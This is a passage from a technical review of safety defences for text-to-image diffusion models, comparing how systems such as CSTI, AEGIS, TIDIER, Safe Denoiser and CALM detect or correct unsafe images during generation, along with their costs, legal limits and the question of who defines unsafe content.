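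Detection also held up better than correction against attackers who knew how DSS works. In the most successful attack on sexual content, 25.5% of prompts produced such content. DSS failed to detect the problem in 2% of prompts, and detected it but did not remove it in the other 23.5%. Across the three attacks designed for DSS, it missed 2% to 10% of sexual prompts. An operator worried about such attackers might therefore do better to refuse flagged requests than to correct the images, provided the detector does not flag too many harmless requests.

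The attack aimed at the correction succeeded on an average of 29% of prompts across three concepts when DSS used nearby references, compared with 83% when DSS used one generic safe reference.

### Avoiding example pictures

All the systems so far describe the unsafe concept in words at some point. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, use a set of unsafe pictures instead. Their method, the Safe Denoiser, corrects the clean estimate itself:

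E_safe = E_data + β · (E_data − E_unsafe)

E_data is the ordinary clean estimate, which is roughly the average of all the pictures the latent could still become. E_unsafe is the average of only the unsafe ones. The weight β is the chance that the picture will be unsafe divided by the chance that it will be safe.

Suppose one number in the latent averages 2 across the possible safe pictures and 6 across the unsafe ones, and the chance of an unsafe picture is 25%. The ordinary estimate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, and β is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The formula gives 3 + (3 − 6) / 3 = 2, which is the safe average. The correction approaches zero as the chance of an unsafe picture approaches zero.

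Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because that would mean comparing the latent with the whole training set at every step. Kim and colleagues replace E_unsafe with a weighted average of stored unsafe pictures, giving the most weight to those closest to the current latent. They replace β with a constant times the latent's average closeness to the stored pictures. The mathematical guarantee of safe output applies to the exact formula but not to this approximation.

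The Safe Denoiser is useful when a prompt doesn't name the unwanted concept. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated Munch's *The Scream* when asked for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, although the prompt didn't mention Munch. With four versions of *The Scream* as its stored pictures, the Safe Denoiser removed the style and kept Barbie.

For nudity, the researchers stored 515 pictures. On adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the attack success rate fell from 96.2% to 63.3% with the Safe Denoiser alone, 60.1% with SAFREE alone and 46.9% with both. Each method seems to stop some prompts that the other misses, but nearly half still get through when both are used. The extra time was only 0.02 seconds per picture. Storing more pictures improved the results.

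The correction can damage far more than its target. In a simpler test, Kim and colleagues used pictures of Chihuahuas to stop a model from drawing that breed. The share of attempts that produced recognisable Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero, but accuracy across the other 999 categories also fell, from 76% to 14%. Stable Diffusion showed no such collapse when the method was added to SAFREE, as the CLIP score fell only from 30.98 to 30.66. One difference is that the Chihuahua correction ran through the middle of denoising, while the nudity correction ran only near the start. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the early timing, with guidance that is strong in a critical window and fades to zero outside it.

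### Errors that the correction inherits

Han and Lee acknowledge that the probe that triggers their corrections may miss whatever NudeNet and the moderation service miss. They therefore rescored the pictures with Q16, which was not used in training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary prompts, Q16 flagged 20% of their policy's pictures as unsafe, compared with 23% of SAFREE's, so the policy did not merely learn to evade the detectors used in training. But the rescoring cannot reveal harms that all three classifiers miss, and Q16 caught only about half of the compositional harms in Zhang, Liang and colleagues' tests.

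The paper lists the version of its moderation service as "text-moderation-latest", which appears to be a model for text. If so, it is unclear how the service scored pictures, and 60% of the unsafe score depends on those scores.

T2S2 inherits the weaknesses of CLIP, which can place a harmless picture close to a banned term because of the picture's style or composition. Sakurai and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a stronger vision-language model or combining several models, but they have not tested either option. They detect with CLIP and score with NudeNet, so their results at least do not rely on the same model for both steps.

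The nudity results for the Safe Denoiser lack that protection. Kim and colleagues chose the 515 stored pictures because NudeNet scored them above 0.6, then used the same detector and threshold to count failures. Nudity that NudeNet misses is therefore absent from both the stored pictures and the failure count. For a broader test covering seven kinds of harm, they drew 3,000 pictures at random from those made with I2P prompts, many of which produce harmless images. The average probability of inappropriate content, as measured by Q16, fell from 22.3% to 18.7% with the Safe Denoiser alone.

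Differences in scoring and set-up also make these systems hard to rank. For undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Sakurai and colleagues report a success rate of 48.4%, Gong and colleagues 93.6%, and Kim and colleagues 96.2%. The gap between Sakurai's and Kim's figures is larger than most of the improvements the defences achieve, even though both teams used NudeNet.

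## When unsafe meaning becomes visible

Tracing depends on unsafe content becoming visible while there is still time to act on it. The systems described so far differ widely in when that happens. In CSTI, the check comes 30% of the way through generation, while in TIDIER it comes at 92%. The table compares them with AEGIS and two other systems that check an unfinished image.

| System | Signal | Harm | Progress | Result at that point |
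|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | Difference the prompt makes to the network's activations | Nudity, violence | 10% to 30% | Catches 94.5% of unsafe requests |
| AEGIS | Similarity of activations to an anchor | Visual synonyms for nudity and violence | "Intermediate" | Synonyms move towards explicit prompts, on average |
| FlowGuard | Noisy latent, filtered and roughly decoded | Unsafe pictures in general | 40% | F1 of 0.86 to 0.90 on familiar models |
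| InGuard | Clean estimate | Pornography, gore, protected characters | 44% to 50% | Nearly as accurate as a check on the finished image |
| TIDIER | Decoded preview, plus evidence from the prompt | Hateful depictions of identity groups | 92% | Catches 93% of harmful pictures |

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. CSTI's 30% and TIDIER's 92% are decision points that the developers chose. For AEGIS, Huang and colleagues give no step number, and they place the convergence at "intermediate" steps in their text but at "late steps" in a figure caption. But the gap between CSTI and TIDIER is too large for the developers' choices alone to explain. The systems use different signals to detect different harms, and TIDIER's preview may also be noisier than necessary.

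### Requests show up before pictures

CSTI measures how the prompt changes the network's response. A prompt for nudity changes that response from the first step, whatever the latent looks like. Li and colleagues could catch more than 85% of unsafe requests 10% of the way through generation, well before much of the picture had formed. TIDIER's preview check has to recognise people and objects, so it can't work until they appear.

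In Huang and colleagues' tests, explicit prompts left traces earlier than visual synonyms did, so CSTI's head start would probably be smaller for synonyms.

This helps explain why CSTI is early, but not why TIDIER is so late. FlowGuard and InGuard also check the partly formed image, but do so by the halfway point of generation.

### When content becomes fixed

Another way to find when a picture's content becomes fixed is to change the prompt partway through generation and see whether the change still has an effect. Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, did this with about 800 combinations of concept and context on five image models. For example, they started with "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and let the model finish. A vision-language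 model then checked whether the person looked old. They used 100 random starting points for each combination and screened out those that produced the concept without the switch.

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed first. Age and gender followed around the middle, and accessories were usually the last human feature to become fixed. The table shows how far generation could go before adding an accessory to the prompt stopped working reliably. (The paper counts the noise that remains, so these figures are one minus its values.)

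| Model | Still works 70% of the time | Still works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% progress | 54% progress |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 47% progress | 59% progress |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% progress | 47% progress |

Models that predict velocity, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, generally fixed their content earlier. For physical traits other than accessories, Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached the halfway mark at 31% progress.

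Context also affected how late a concept could be added. Görgün and colleagues could add medical scrubs later in a hospital scene than in a street scene, and a cat later than a horse in a living room. Stereotypes are associations that the model may have learned well, so they might also enter a picture fairly late, but the study did not test them.

A defence usually needs to remove a concept, which seems to be harder than inserting one. When Görgün and colleagues started with the concept in the prompt and then took it out, they had to make the change considerably earlier for it to work than in the insertion tests. They treat these results as less reliable because starting with the concept primes the model towards it, and because the pattern varied between concepts. But a defence faces the same priming when a user's prompt asks for something unsafe from the first step.

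### Why broad features come first

The theory of critical windows gives a reason for this order. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) considers adding noise to a finished picture of a cat and then denoising it. With a little noise, the result is the same cat with small changes, while with a lot, it could be a picture of anything. In between, there may be a range of noise levels at which the result is still a cat, but not necessarily the same kind.

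Li and Chen prove that such a range exists if the data form clusters and the cat clusters are closer to each other than to anything else. On their time scale for adding noise, it runs roughly from

ln(largest distance between cat clusters) to ln(smallest distance from a cat cluster to any other cluster)

If those distances are 10 and 100, the range runs from about 2.3 to 4.6. Generation goes from more noise to less, so it starts at the high end of this range. "Cat" therefore becomes fixed near 4.6, and the kind of cat only near 2.3. If the clusters contain smaller clusters, the same thing happens at each level, so generation fixes increasingly fine distinctions.

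*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) reports that, in practice, broad categories become fixed before narrower ones. Whether a picture will show an animal or a vehicle becomes fixed at about twice the noise level at which the kind of animal does. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that, for two simple clusters, the width of the window in which a feature becomes fixed does not depend on the number of dimensions, so this can happen abruptly even in a large picture.

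Physicists describe the same events as symmetry breaking. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026), possible paths branch towards separate outcomes, such as a cat or a dog. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026), however, reports that the split is even only when the data are symmetric. More typically, a new possible outcome appears beside an existing one. The safe and unsafe versions of a scene are unlikely to be symmetric, so the uneven case probably applies here.

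Li and Chen's proofs assume idealised data and a perfect denoiser, so they support an order of events but not a particular percentage. A defender would also want to know when a specific distinction becomes fixed. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) provides a method for estimating this in trained models, including for a choice between two classes. Applying the method to matched safe and unsafe pictures might show when that choice is made, without relying on a safety classifier.

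### Do harmful combinations form later?

Critical-window theory gives some reason to expect that they do. Small differences between images become fixed late in generation, and a picture of a man near explosives may differ only slightly from one of the same man near ordinary boxes.

Görgün and colleagues ran five tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in which they added two concepts at once. Most pairs, such as a coat and snowy weather, behaved much as the concepts did when added separately. One pair, "female" and "sketch", could be added later in the generation process when combined than when added separately. The tests measured only whether each concept appeared, not how the two related to each other.

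*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* also found that paths branch at nearly the same time as the denoiser starts to need information from distant parts of the image. A relation between a person and an object often depends on such information, so many relations may form at about the same time as the main content.

TIDIER's repair tests are more direct evidence. The simplest repair goes back to 36% progress and continues with a harmless prompt, so it is close to a removal experiment. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues report that it succeeded for 41% of explicit prompts and 24% of implicit ones, which contain a stereotype but no slur. In most cases, the harm survived even though the prompt was harmless from 36% progress onward. It survived more often for implicit prompts, which is the opposite of what one would expect if combinations formed last.

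The repair results call for caution because TIDIER's own score determined which repairs succeeded, and going back may leave traces of the nearly finished picture in the latent, which would make the harm look more firmly fixed than it was. The timing results also combine explicit and implicit prompts in equal numbers, so they cannot show whether TIDIER detects one kind sooner.

### A noisy preview

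If much of the harm is already fixed at 36% progress, the preview may be causing TIDIER's delay. In the paper's formulas, TIDIER decodes the current latent, which still contains noise, instead of the clean estimate. In the first section's worked example, TIDIER would therefore decode the noisy value of 0.8, although the clean value was 2 and even an imperfect forecast gave 1.8.

Results from other systems make this explanation plausible. Yang and colleagues, who developed FlowGuard, found that ordinary image classifiers do little better than chance on noisy intermediate pictures. FlowGuard also decodes the noisy latent, but it filters out much of the noise and uses a classifier trained first on clean or nearly finished pictures and then on noisier ones. TIDIER instead uses a frozen CLIP encoder and compares the preview with anchors made from finished pictures.

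Systems that use the clean estimate can recognise content sooner. Han and Lee report that decoding this estimate gives a reliable signal of unsafe content during denoising. *InGuard* checks the estimate by the halfway point, which saves 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps when it stops a request.

The claim that the noisy preview delays TIDIER is an inference from its published method. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues did not test it, and their code could differ from their formulas. They say early previews contain too little structure to separate harmful pictures from safe ones. This could be true whether the structure is missing from the picture or hidden by noise.

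A simple experiment could test whether noise is the main cause of the delay in detection. Researchers would rerun TIDIER's test prompts and decode both the noisy latent and the clean estimate at every fifth step. They would score both previews against the same anchors, setting the thresholds at each step to flag the same share of harmless pictures. If the clean estimate reached 93% recall by the halfway point and the noisy latent did not, noise would be the main cause. If both improved only near the end, the cause would more likely be the harms themselves or the anchors. Reporting explicit and implicit prompts separately would show whether combinations take longer to recognise.

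The clean estimate might still not help detect every kind of harm. Early in denoising, it resembles an average of many possible pictures, which may be enough to recognise a nude figure but not to tell explosives from boxes.

### Acting early or late

When a system stops unsafe requests, waiting longer wastes only computation. Stopping at 92% progress saves four of 50 updates, while CSTI saves 35. But an earlier decision uses less evidence, and CSTI's detection rate for unsafe requests was several percentage points lower with a single reading at 10% progress than with one at 30%.

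A system that corrects a picture during generation also has to consider how much the picture can still change. Görgün and colleagues edited pictures by changing the prompt during generation, and found that earlier changes worked more often but altered more of the picture. When changes were made early enough to work 90% of the time, the edited picture's similarity to the original was 0.77. At a later point, where changes worked only 30% of the time, the similarity was 0.93.

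Kaippilly Mana and colleagues varied the step at which TIDIER checks the preview. The last column is LPIPS, which measures how much repair changed the picture.

| Check after step | Progress | Harmful pictures detected | Successful repairs | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 69% | 49% | 0.17 |
| 42 | 84% | 80% | 64% | 0.21 |
| 44 | 88% | 88% | 76% | 0.24 |
| 46 | 92% | 93% | 79% | 0.25 |
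| 47 | 94% | 94% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 48 | 96% | 95% | 74% | 0.35 |

Detection keeps improving, but repair is most successful at step 47 and then gets worse. The difference between steps 46 and 47 is too small to matter. The sweep includes no false-positive rates, so the later checks may have flagged more harmless pictures as well.

Most of the early improvement in repair comes from detecting more pictures. If undetected pictures never count as successes, TIDIER repaired 71% of the pictures it flagged at step 40, about 85% at steps 44 to 47, and 78% at step 48. The rate may be lower at step 40 because TIDIER more often identifies the wrong concept from a noisier preview, and so chooses the wrong replacement.

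The drop at step 48 is harder to explain. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues argue that a very late check leaves too few steps for correction, but in this sweep TIDIER always returned to step 18, so it had 32 steps left no matter when it checked. Perhaps it returns by adding noise to the latent it has just checked, and a more finished latent keeps more of the harmful content. If so, reloading a saved latent would let TIDIER check later without this drop.

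Repair succeeded most often when generation returned to step 22 (80%), compared with 62% from step 10, 79% from step 18 and 74% from step 26. The decline after step 22 fits Görgün and colleagues' finding that later changes to the prompt have less effect. That finding doesn't explain the low rate from step 10, since returning earlier should give the new prompt more influence. TIDIER also mixes in a neutral reference picture, and perhaps less of that picture survives when more steps follow.

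For models that fix their content early, a check at the halfway point may be too late to correct the image by changing the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding an accessory to the prompt at that point works less than half the time, and most other human features are fixed even earlier. The operator would have to stop the request, go back to an earlier step, or use a stronger correction. A policy that learns when to act, as in *SafeGuide*, can choose a better moment only if it has a usable signal by that moment.

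If the clean estimate let TIDIER recognise harm halfway through, going back would also take less computation. Checking at step 25 and returning to step 18 would take 57 steps in all, compared with 78 for the current check at step 46.

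## What tracing requires of a defender, and whether it replaces the list

Signs of unsafe content often appear while there is still time to act on them, but a defender has to know which signs to look for. Huang and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, make the fullest case for looking inside the model instead of at the prompt. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can describe the same unsafe picture in an unlimited number of ways.
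2. A list covers only the words or concepts that someone put on it.
3. Different descriptions of the same unsafe picture produce similar activity inside the model as the picture forms.
4. Defenders should therefore watch for that activity instead of trying to list the descriptions.

### Testing the argument

Nobody can list every wording. Huang and colleagues note that people can keep inventing visual synonyms, and that anyone with ordinary access to an image service can use them. But a defender needs to stop only the wordings that make the model draw something unsafe, and the model limits which ones do.

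Whether a list covers only what someone named depends on the kind of list. A word list misses synonyms. A method that starts from a named concept and changes how the model draws can do much better. ConceptPrune and CAD each stopped almost nine in ten nudity synonyms without having been given any. But blocking one concept doesn't necessarily help with another. Park, Lee and Shim give evidence for this in *Keep It CALM* (October 2026), which examines how Stable Diffusion's text encoder represents seven categories of harm, such as hate, violence and self-harm.

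Park, Lee and Shim took 30 terms for each category and found the main directions along which the terms' embeddings vary. They measured how much two categories share those directions, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Pairs of unsafe categories averaged 0.028, barely more than unrelated harmless topics (0.021) and much less than groups of dog breeds (0.076). People apparently use "unsafe" for several different things, which the encoder does not group together. A combined representation built from six categories covered the seventh much less well than those six, even when it was allowed more directions.

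This analysis covers only the text encoder. The categories might have more in common inside the denoiser, a question Park, Lee and Shim leave to future work.

In AEGIS, visual synonyms moved towards explicit prompts during denoising, which directly supports the claim that different descriptions converge. Another of Huang and colleagues' tests suggests that a defender has to choose the right attention heads to keep the pictures usable. Pushing on randomly chosen heads also reduced attack success to 1% or less, but it ruined the pictures. FID rose to 260 for nudity and 549 for violence, compared with 69 and 67 for the selected heads.

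However, the evidence is narrower than the claim, because it covers only nudity and bloody violence. The anchor for violence is "A photo of a bloody violent scene". A picture of someone being strangled or threatened with a gun may contain no blood, and it is unclear whether such a picture would converge on the same anchor.

The argument also assumes that harmless images don't converge on the anchor. If an image of a chef chopping tomatoes does, watching for convergence will block harmless images, just as adding "red" to a word list would. AEGIS handled such lookalikes well in a test, but the test used only five prompts per concept.

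### Does the list disappear?

The main objection to the argument is that a defender can measure convergence only towards a target, and someone has to choose that target. It is the anchor prompt in AEGIS, a set of examples labelled as nudity or violence in CSTI, and a graph of stereotypes in TIDIER. The Safe Denoiser needs no description of the harm, but it still needs a folder of pictures that someone considered unsafe. On this view, tracing still uses a list, but of meanings instead of words.

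I think the objection is right, but a list of meanings can be much shorter.

AEGIS needed only one anchor to reduce the success rate of violence synonyms to zero. CSTI caught most adversarial prompts even though Li and colleagues trained it without any. The length of a list of unsafe concepts depends on how many kinds of harm the operator cares about, and there are far fewer of these than ways to describe them.

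CALM, the defence that Park, Lee and Shim propose, pairs each unsafe term with a harmless alternative and moves the embedding of an unsafe prompt towards the harmless side. During the first 30% of denoising, it also removes the part of the guidance difference that points in the unsafe direction. The prompt determines which categories apply and the forming image affects the size of the correction, so CALM is partly blocking and partly tracing.

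In a small test with three samples of 30 prompts, 7% of attacks succeeded against CALM. Halving the number of pairs raised this to only about 11%, an increase of four prompts out of 90. Replacing the pairs with one general "unsafe" component raised it to 46%. A few anchors can therefore cover many wordings of a harm, but a single anchor for everything unsafe works badly.

Harms that nobody has named are a harder problem. TIDIER missed most of the harms its developers withheld from the graph until people reviewed and added them. Some harms may not be in the model at all. If an extremist group adopts a harmless cartoon animal as its symbol, a model trained before then won't have learned to connect the animal with hatred, so a picture of it would not converge on any anchor for hate. Someone has to notice the new meaning and add it. Tracing could then help with the many ways of describing the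 animal, but like a filter, it would have trouble telling the symbol from an ordinary cartoon.

Tracing can therefore replace much of the list of wordings, but not the list of harms.

### What each system needs

The table compares three tracing systems with CALM. The overhead figures come from different image models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Requirement | AEGIS | CSTI | TIDIER | CALM |
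|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Read and change attention heads | Read one block and stop generation | None for prompt repair; decode, rewind and edit the latent for the picture check | Change the prompt embedding and the noise prediction |
| Anchors | One prompt per concept | None stored separately from the examples | 49 harmful concepts, plus safe contexts | 30 pairs in each of seven categories |
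| Labelled examples | 60 unsafe and 60 harmless prompts per concept | 144 unsafe and 256 harmless per concept, plus 200 harmless for the threshold | Hate-speech collections, used to build the graph | None beyond the pairs |
| Refitting | For each model and concept | For each model and concept | New graph entries for new concepts; same graph for both models tested | New embeddings for each text encoder |
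| Thresholds and settings | Share of heads, strength and gate | One threshold per detector | Several, for detection, repair and stopping | Same settings for all test prompts |
| Running cost | 28% more time | Little extra for allowed requests; 61% to 72% less time for stopped ones | 2% more time, or 74% more with a repair | 39% more time |
| Human work | Choose the anchor and examples | Choose the examples | Review every addition to the graph | Review pairs that a language model wrote, if the operator wants them checked |

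Refitting takes less computation than the table might suggest. Fitting a CSTI detector takes 600 partial generations if each example needs one. At Li and colleagues' speeds, that would take about 19 minutes on Stable Diffusion XL and just under four hours on Z-Image. Detectors for the same model can also share harmless examples.

People's time is likely to be the larger burden. An operator covering 14 kinds of harm on three image models would need 42 CSTI detectors and more than 2,000 unsafe examples. Someone has to decide what belongs in each category, check the examples and work out why a detector fails after a model update. They may also need to adjust settings for each category. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a strength of 6.0 for nudity and 4.5 for violence.

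CSTI also requires the model to run both with and without the prompt at each step. Some fast models skip the run without the prompt. A defender could add it back for the early steps, but this would add computation that CSTI otherwise almost entirely avoids.

### How many stopped requests are unsafe

On a service where one request in a thousand is unsafe, almost every request a detector flags will be harmless, even if the detector catches 95% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones.

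Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are unsafe and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 requests it stops, 95 are unsafe, or about 1.9%. In general,

share of stopped requests that are unsafe = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of all requests that are unsafe. The result depends heavily on b:

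| Unsafe share of all requests | Unsafe requests stopped, per 100,000 | Harmless requests stopped, per 100,000 | Unsafe share of stopped requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 67.9% |

In the first row, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the stopped requests to be unsafe. CSTI's calibration rule cannot reach that rate with 200 harmless prompts, because p cannot go below 1/201, or about 0.5%. It would need more than 1,000 such prompts. The stricter threshold would also catch fewer unsafe requests, and detection rates measured at 5% false positives do not show how many fewer.

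A prompt filter with the same two error rates would stop the same share of harmless requests, but it would do so before the service spent any time generating the image.

The operator's response to a flagged request matters as much as the error rate. With CSTI, a false alarm leaves the user without a picture, while with AEGIS it causes at most some unwanted changes. An operator could also let flagged requests finish and examine the pictures more closely. If this second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first, it would stop about 90 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones, so 27% of the stopped requests would be unsafe. In practice, the two checks would share some mistakes, and finishing the pictures would lose the time saved by stopping early. Refusing outright makes more sense for an account that has already sent many unsafe requests, because its traffic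 is closer to the last row of the table.

### Who can run a tracing system

Huang and colleagues assume the defender has full white-box access, meaning the defender can read and change the model's internal activations. A company has this access if it hosts its own image model or runs someone else's open model on its own machines. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it would also have to check that the tracing system still works on each altered version.

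A business that buys pictures through another company's interface does not have this access. It can still use filters and rewrite prompts, as the first stage of TIDIER does. A provider could also return a risk score with each picture, but the customer would have to trust the score without being able to check it.

Publishers of open weights can build a tracing system, but they can't make anyone use it. AEGIS, CSTI and TIDIER all leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are as easy to leave out as to add. Concept erasure is built into the weights, though later fine-tuning may bring the concept back. Erasure and filtered training data are therefore still useful to publishers, even if tracing works better on a hosted service.

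### Generators that do not use diffusion

Some leading image generators have no denoising steps to trace. OpenAI has described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, and xAI has said the same of Aurora, which it released for its chatbot Grok in 2024. An autoregressive generator predicts tokens, small pieces of image data, one after another from the prompt and the tokens before them. Companies often disclose little about how newer generators are designed, so outsiders may not know whether one uses diffusion.

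Prompt filters, prompt repair and filters on finished pictures work with both diffusion and autoregressive models. Autoregressive models also have attention heads, so a developer could search for the ones that respond to an anchor. Some of these models also use classifier-free guidance, so a detector could compare their activity with and without the prompt.

The clean estimate does not carry over to a model that generates an image token by token, because the model has no noisy version of the whole picture to predict the result from. If it draws from top to bottom, the first half of the sequence shows the top of the picture clearly and none of the rest. A harmful combination of a face at the top and an object at the bottom would become visible only late. A defender could then delete the most recent tokens and generate them again, instead of rewinding to a noisier latent.

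These possible defences are untested. AEGIS became much weaker when its developers moved it from Stable Diffusion to FLUX.1, even though both are diffusion models, so a larger change of design could weaken it further.

Other generators, such as OmniGen2, use a language model to interpret the request and a diffusion model to draw the picture, which leaves denoising steps that a defender can use. In Park, Lee and Shim's tests, CALM reduced the attack success rate on OmniGen2 from 62% to 19%.

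### Examples that are illegal to make

Fitting a tracing system usually means running the image model on examples of the harm. For child sexual abuse material, this could be a crime. In the UK, making, possessing or distributing such images is illegal even if AI produced them, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The campaign group CARE wrote in *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) that criminal liability prevented developers from carrying out safety tests.

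The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", which is something made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition covers programs, electronic information and services, so it can include both altered model weights and a website that runs them. The offence can therefore apply to people who modify open models, whom the publisher cannot control. According to the factsheet, it targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

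The Act also contains a "technology testing defence", which lets the Secretary of State permit organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers.

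Before testing, a developer would need to confirm that the Act's testing provision is in force and that the regulations cover both the organisation and the work it plans to do. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). By default, though, ministers appoint the date on which each provision starts, under section 255 of the Act. In late August, the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force.

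The new offence has a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The person charged has to prove that the defence applies, and it covers only this offence, not other laws on abuse images, so it would be an uncertain basis for routine testing. Stopping CSTI's training runs before the final decoding might not avoid the problem either, because a court might not treat an undecoded latent as harmless data.

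A defender doesn't always need illegal examples. CALM's anchors are words, which the text encoder can process without producing a picture. A defender can also train one detector to recognise children and another to recognise sexual content, using only lawful material, and refuse any request that triggers both. But a detector may perform worse on a combination it has never seen, as a classifier did in Zhang, Liang and colleagues' tests of other compositional harms.

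Without authorised testing, a developer cannot measure how often such a defence fails on the material it is supposed to prevent. Outside researchers have the same difficulty, because they cannot publish a shared set of illegal images for comparing defences.

### Who decides what is unsafe

The law defines child abuse images, but operators have to define most other unsafe content themselves. The choice of anchors can obscure these decisions. Park, Lee and Shim had a language model write the terms for CALM, and they publish the full list, so readers can dispute the choices. The unsafe terms for self-harm include "depression", "hopelessness" and "bleeding", and those for sexual content include "intimacy" and "passionate".

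Many people would disagree with some of these choices. A mental health charity might want a picture about depression, but CALM's list treats "depression" as unsafe and pairs it with "low mood". If the charity's prompt had a similarity of, say, 0.70 to "depression" and 0.62 to "low mood", it would fall on the unsafe side of that pair, and CALM might soften the picture's subject. The paper also lists "bleeding" both as an unsafe term for self-harm and as an acceptable term for medical emergencies. Both entries are reasonable, because the word alone does not determine whether a picture is acceptable.

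A test can share a defence's assumptions about what counts as unsafe. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM reduced the average rate of unsafe pictures across seven categories from 38% to 16%, according to a vision-language model that also counted implied evidence of harm. Someone who accepted implied harm in a news illustration or a film poster would want a different count, and might rank the defences differently.

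Human review helps but does not remove the disagreement. The reviewers of TIDIER's graph had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reviewers from the groups that the stereotypes target might still judge some entries differently. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues note that suppressing too much can also harm those groups, for example by removing them from pictures. They suggest letting users adjust the strength of the repairs within safe limits. This would settle some disagreements about taste, but the operator would still set the limits.

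Publishing the list lets people challenge it, but it also helps anyone trying to get around it. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues warn that their collection of slurs and stereotypes could be used to probe safety filters, so they release it only for research and recommend access controls for deployed systems. Park, Lee and Shim likewise say that attackers with full access to CALM's anchors remain a challenge. But secrecy can hide gaps from users, who could not tell that Stable Diffusion's safety checker ignored violence until researchers recovered its hidden list. An operator could publish its categories and let users appeal, while showing the exact anchors only to independent reviewers. Users would then know which subjects the operator restricts, though they would still have to trust the reviewers.
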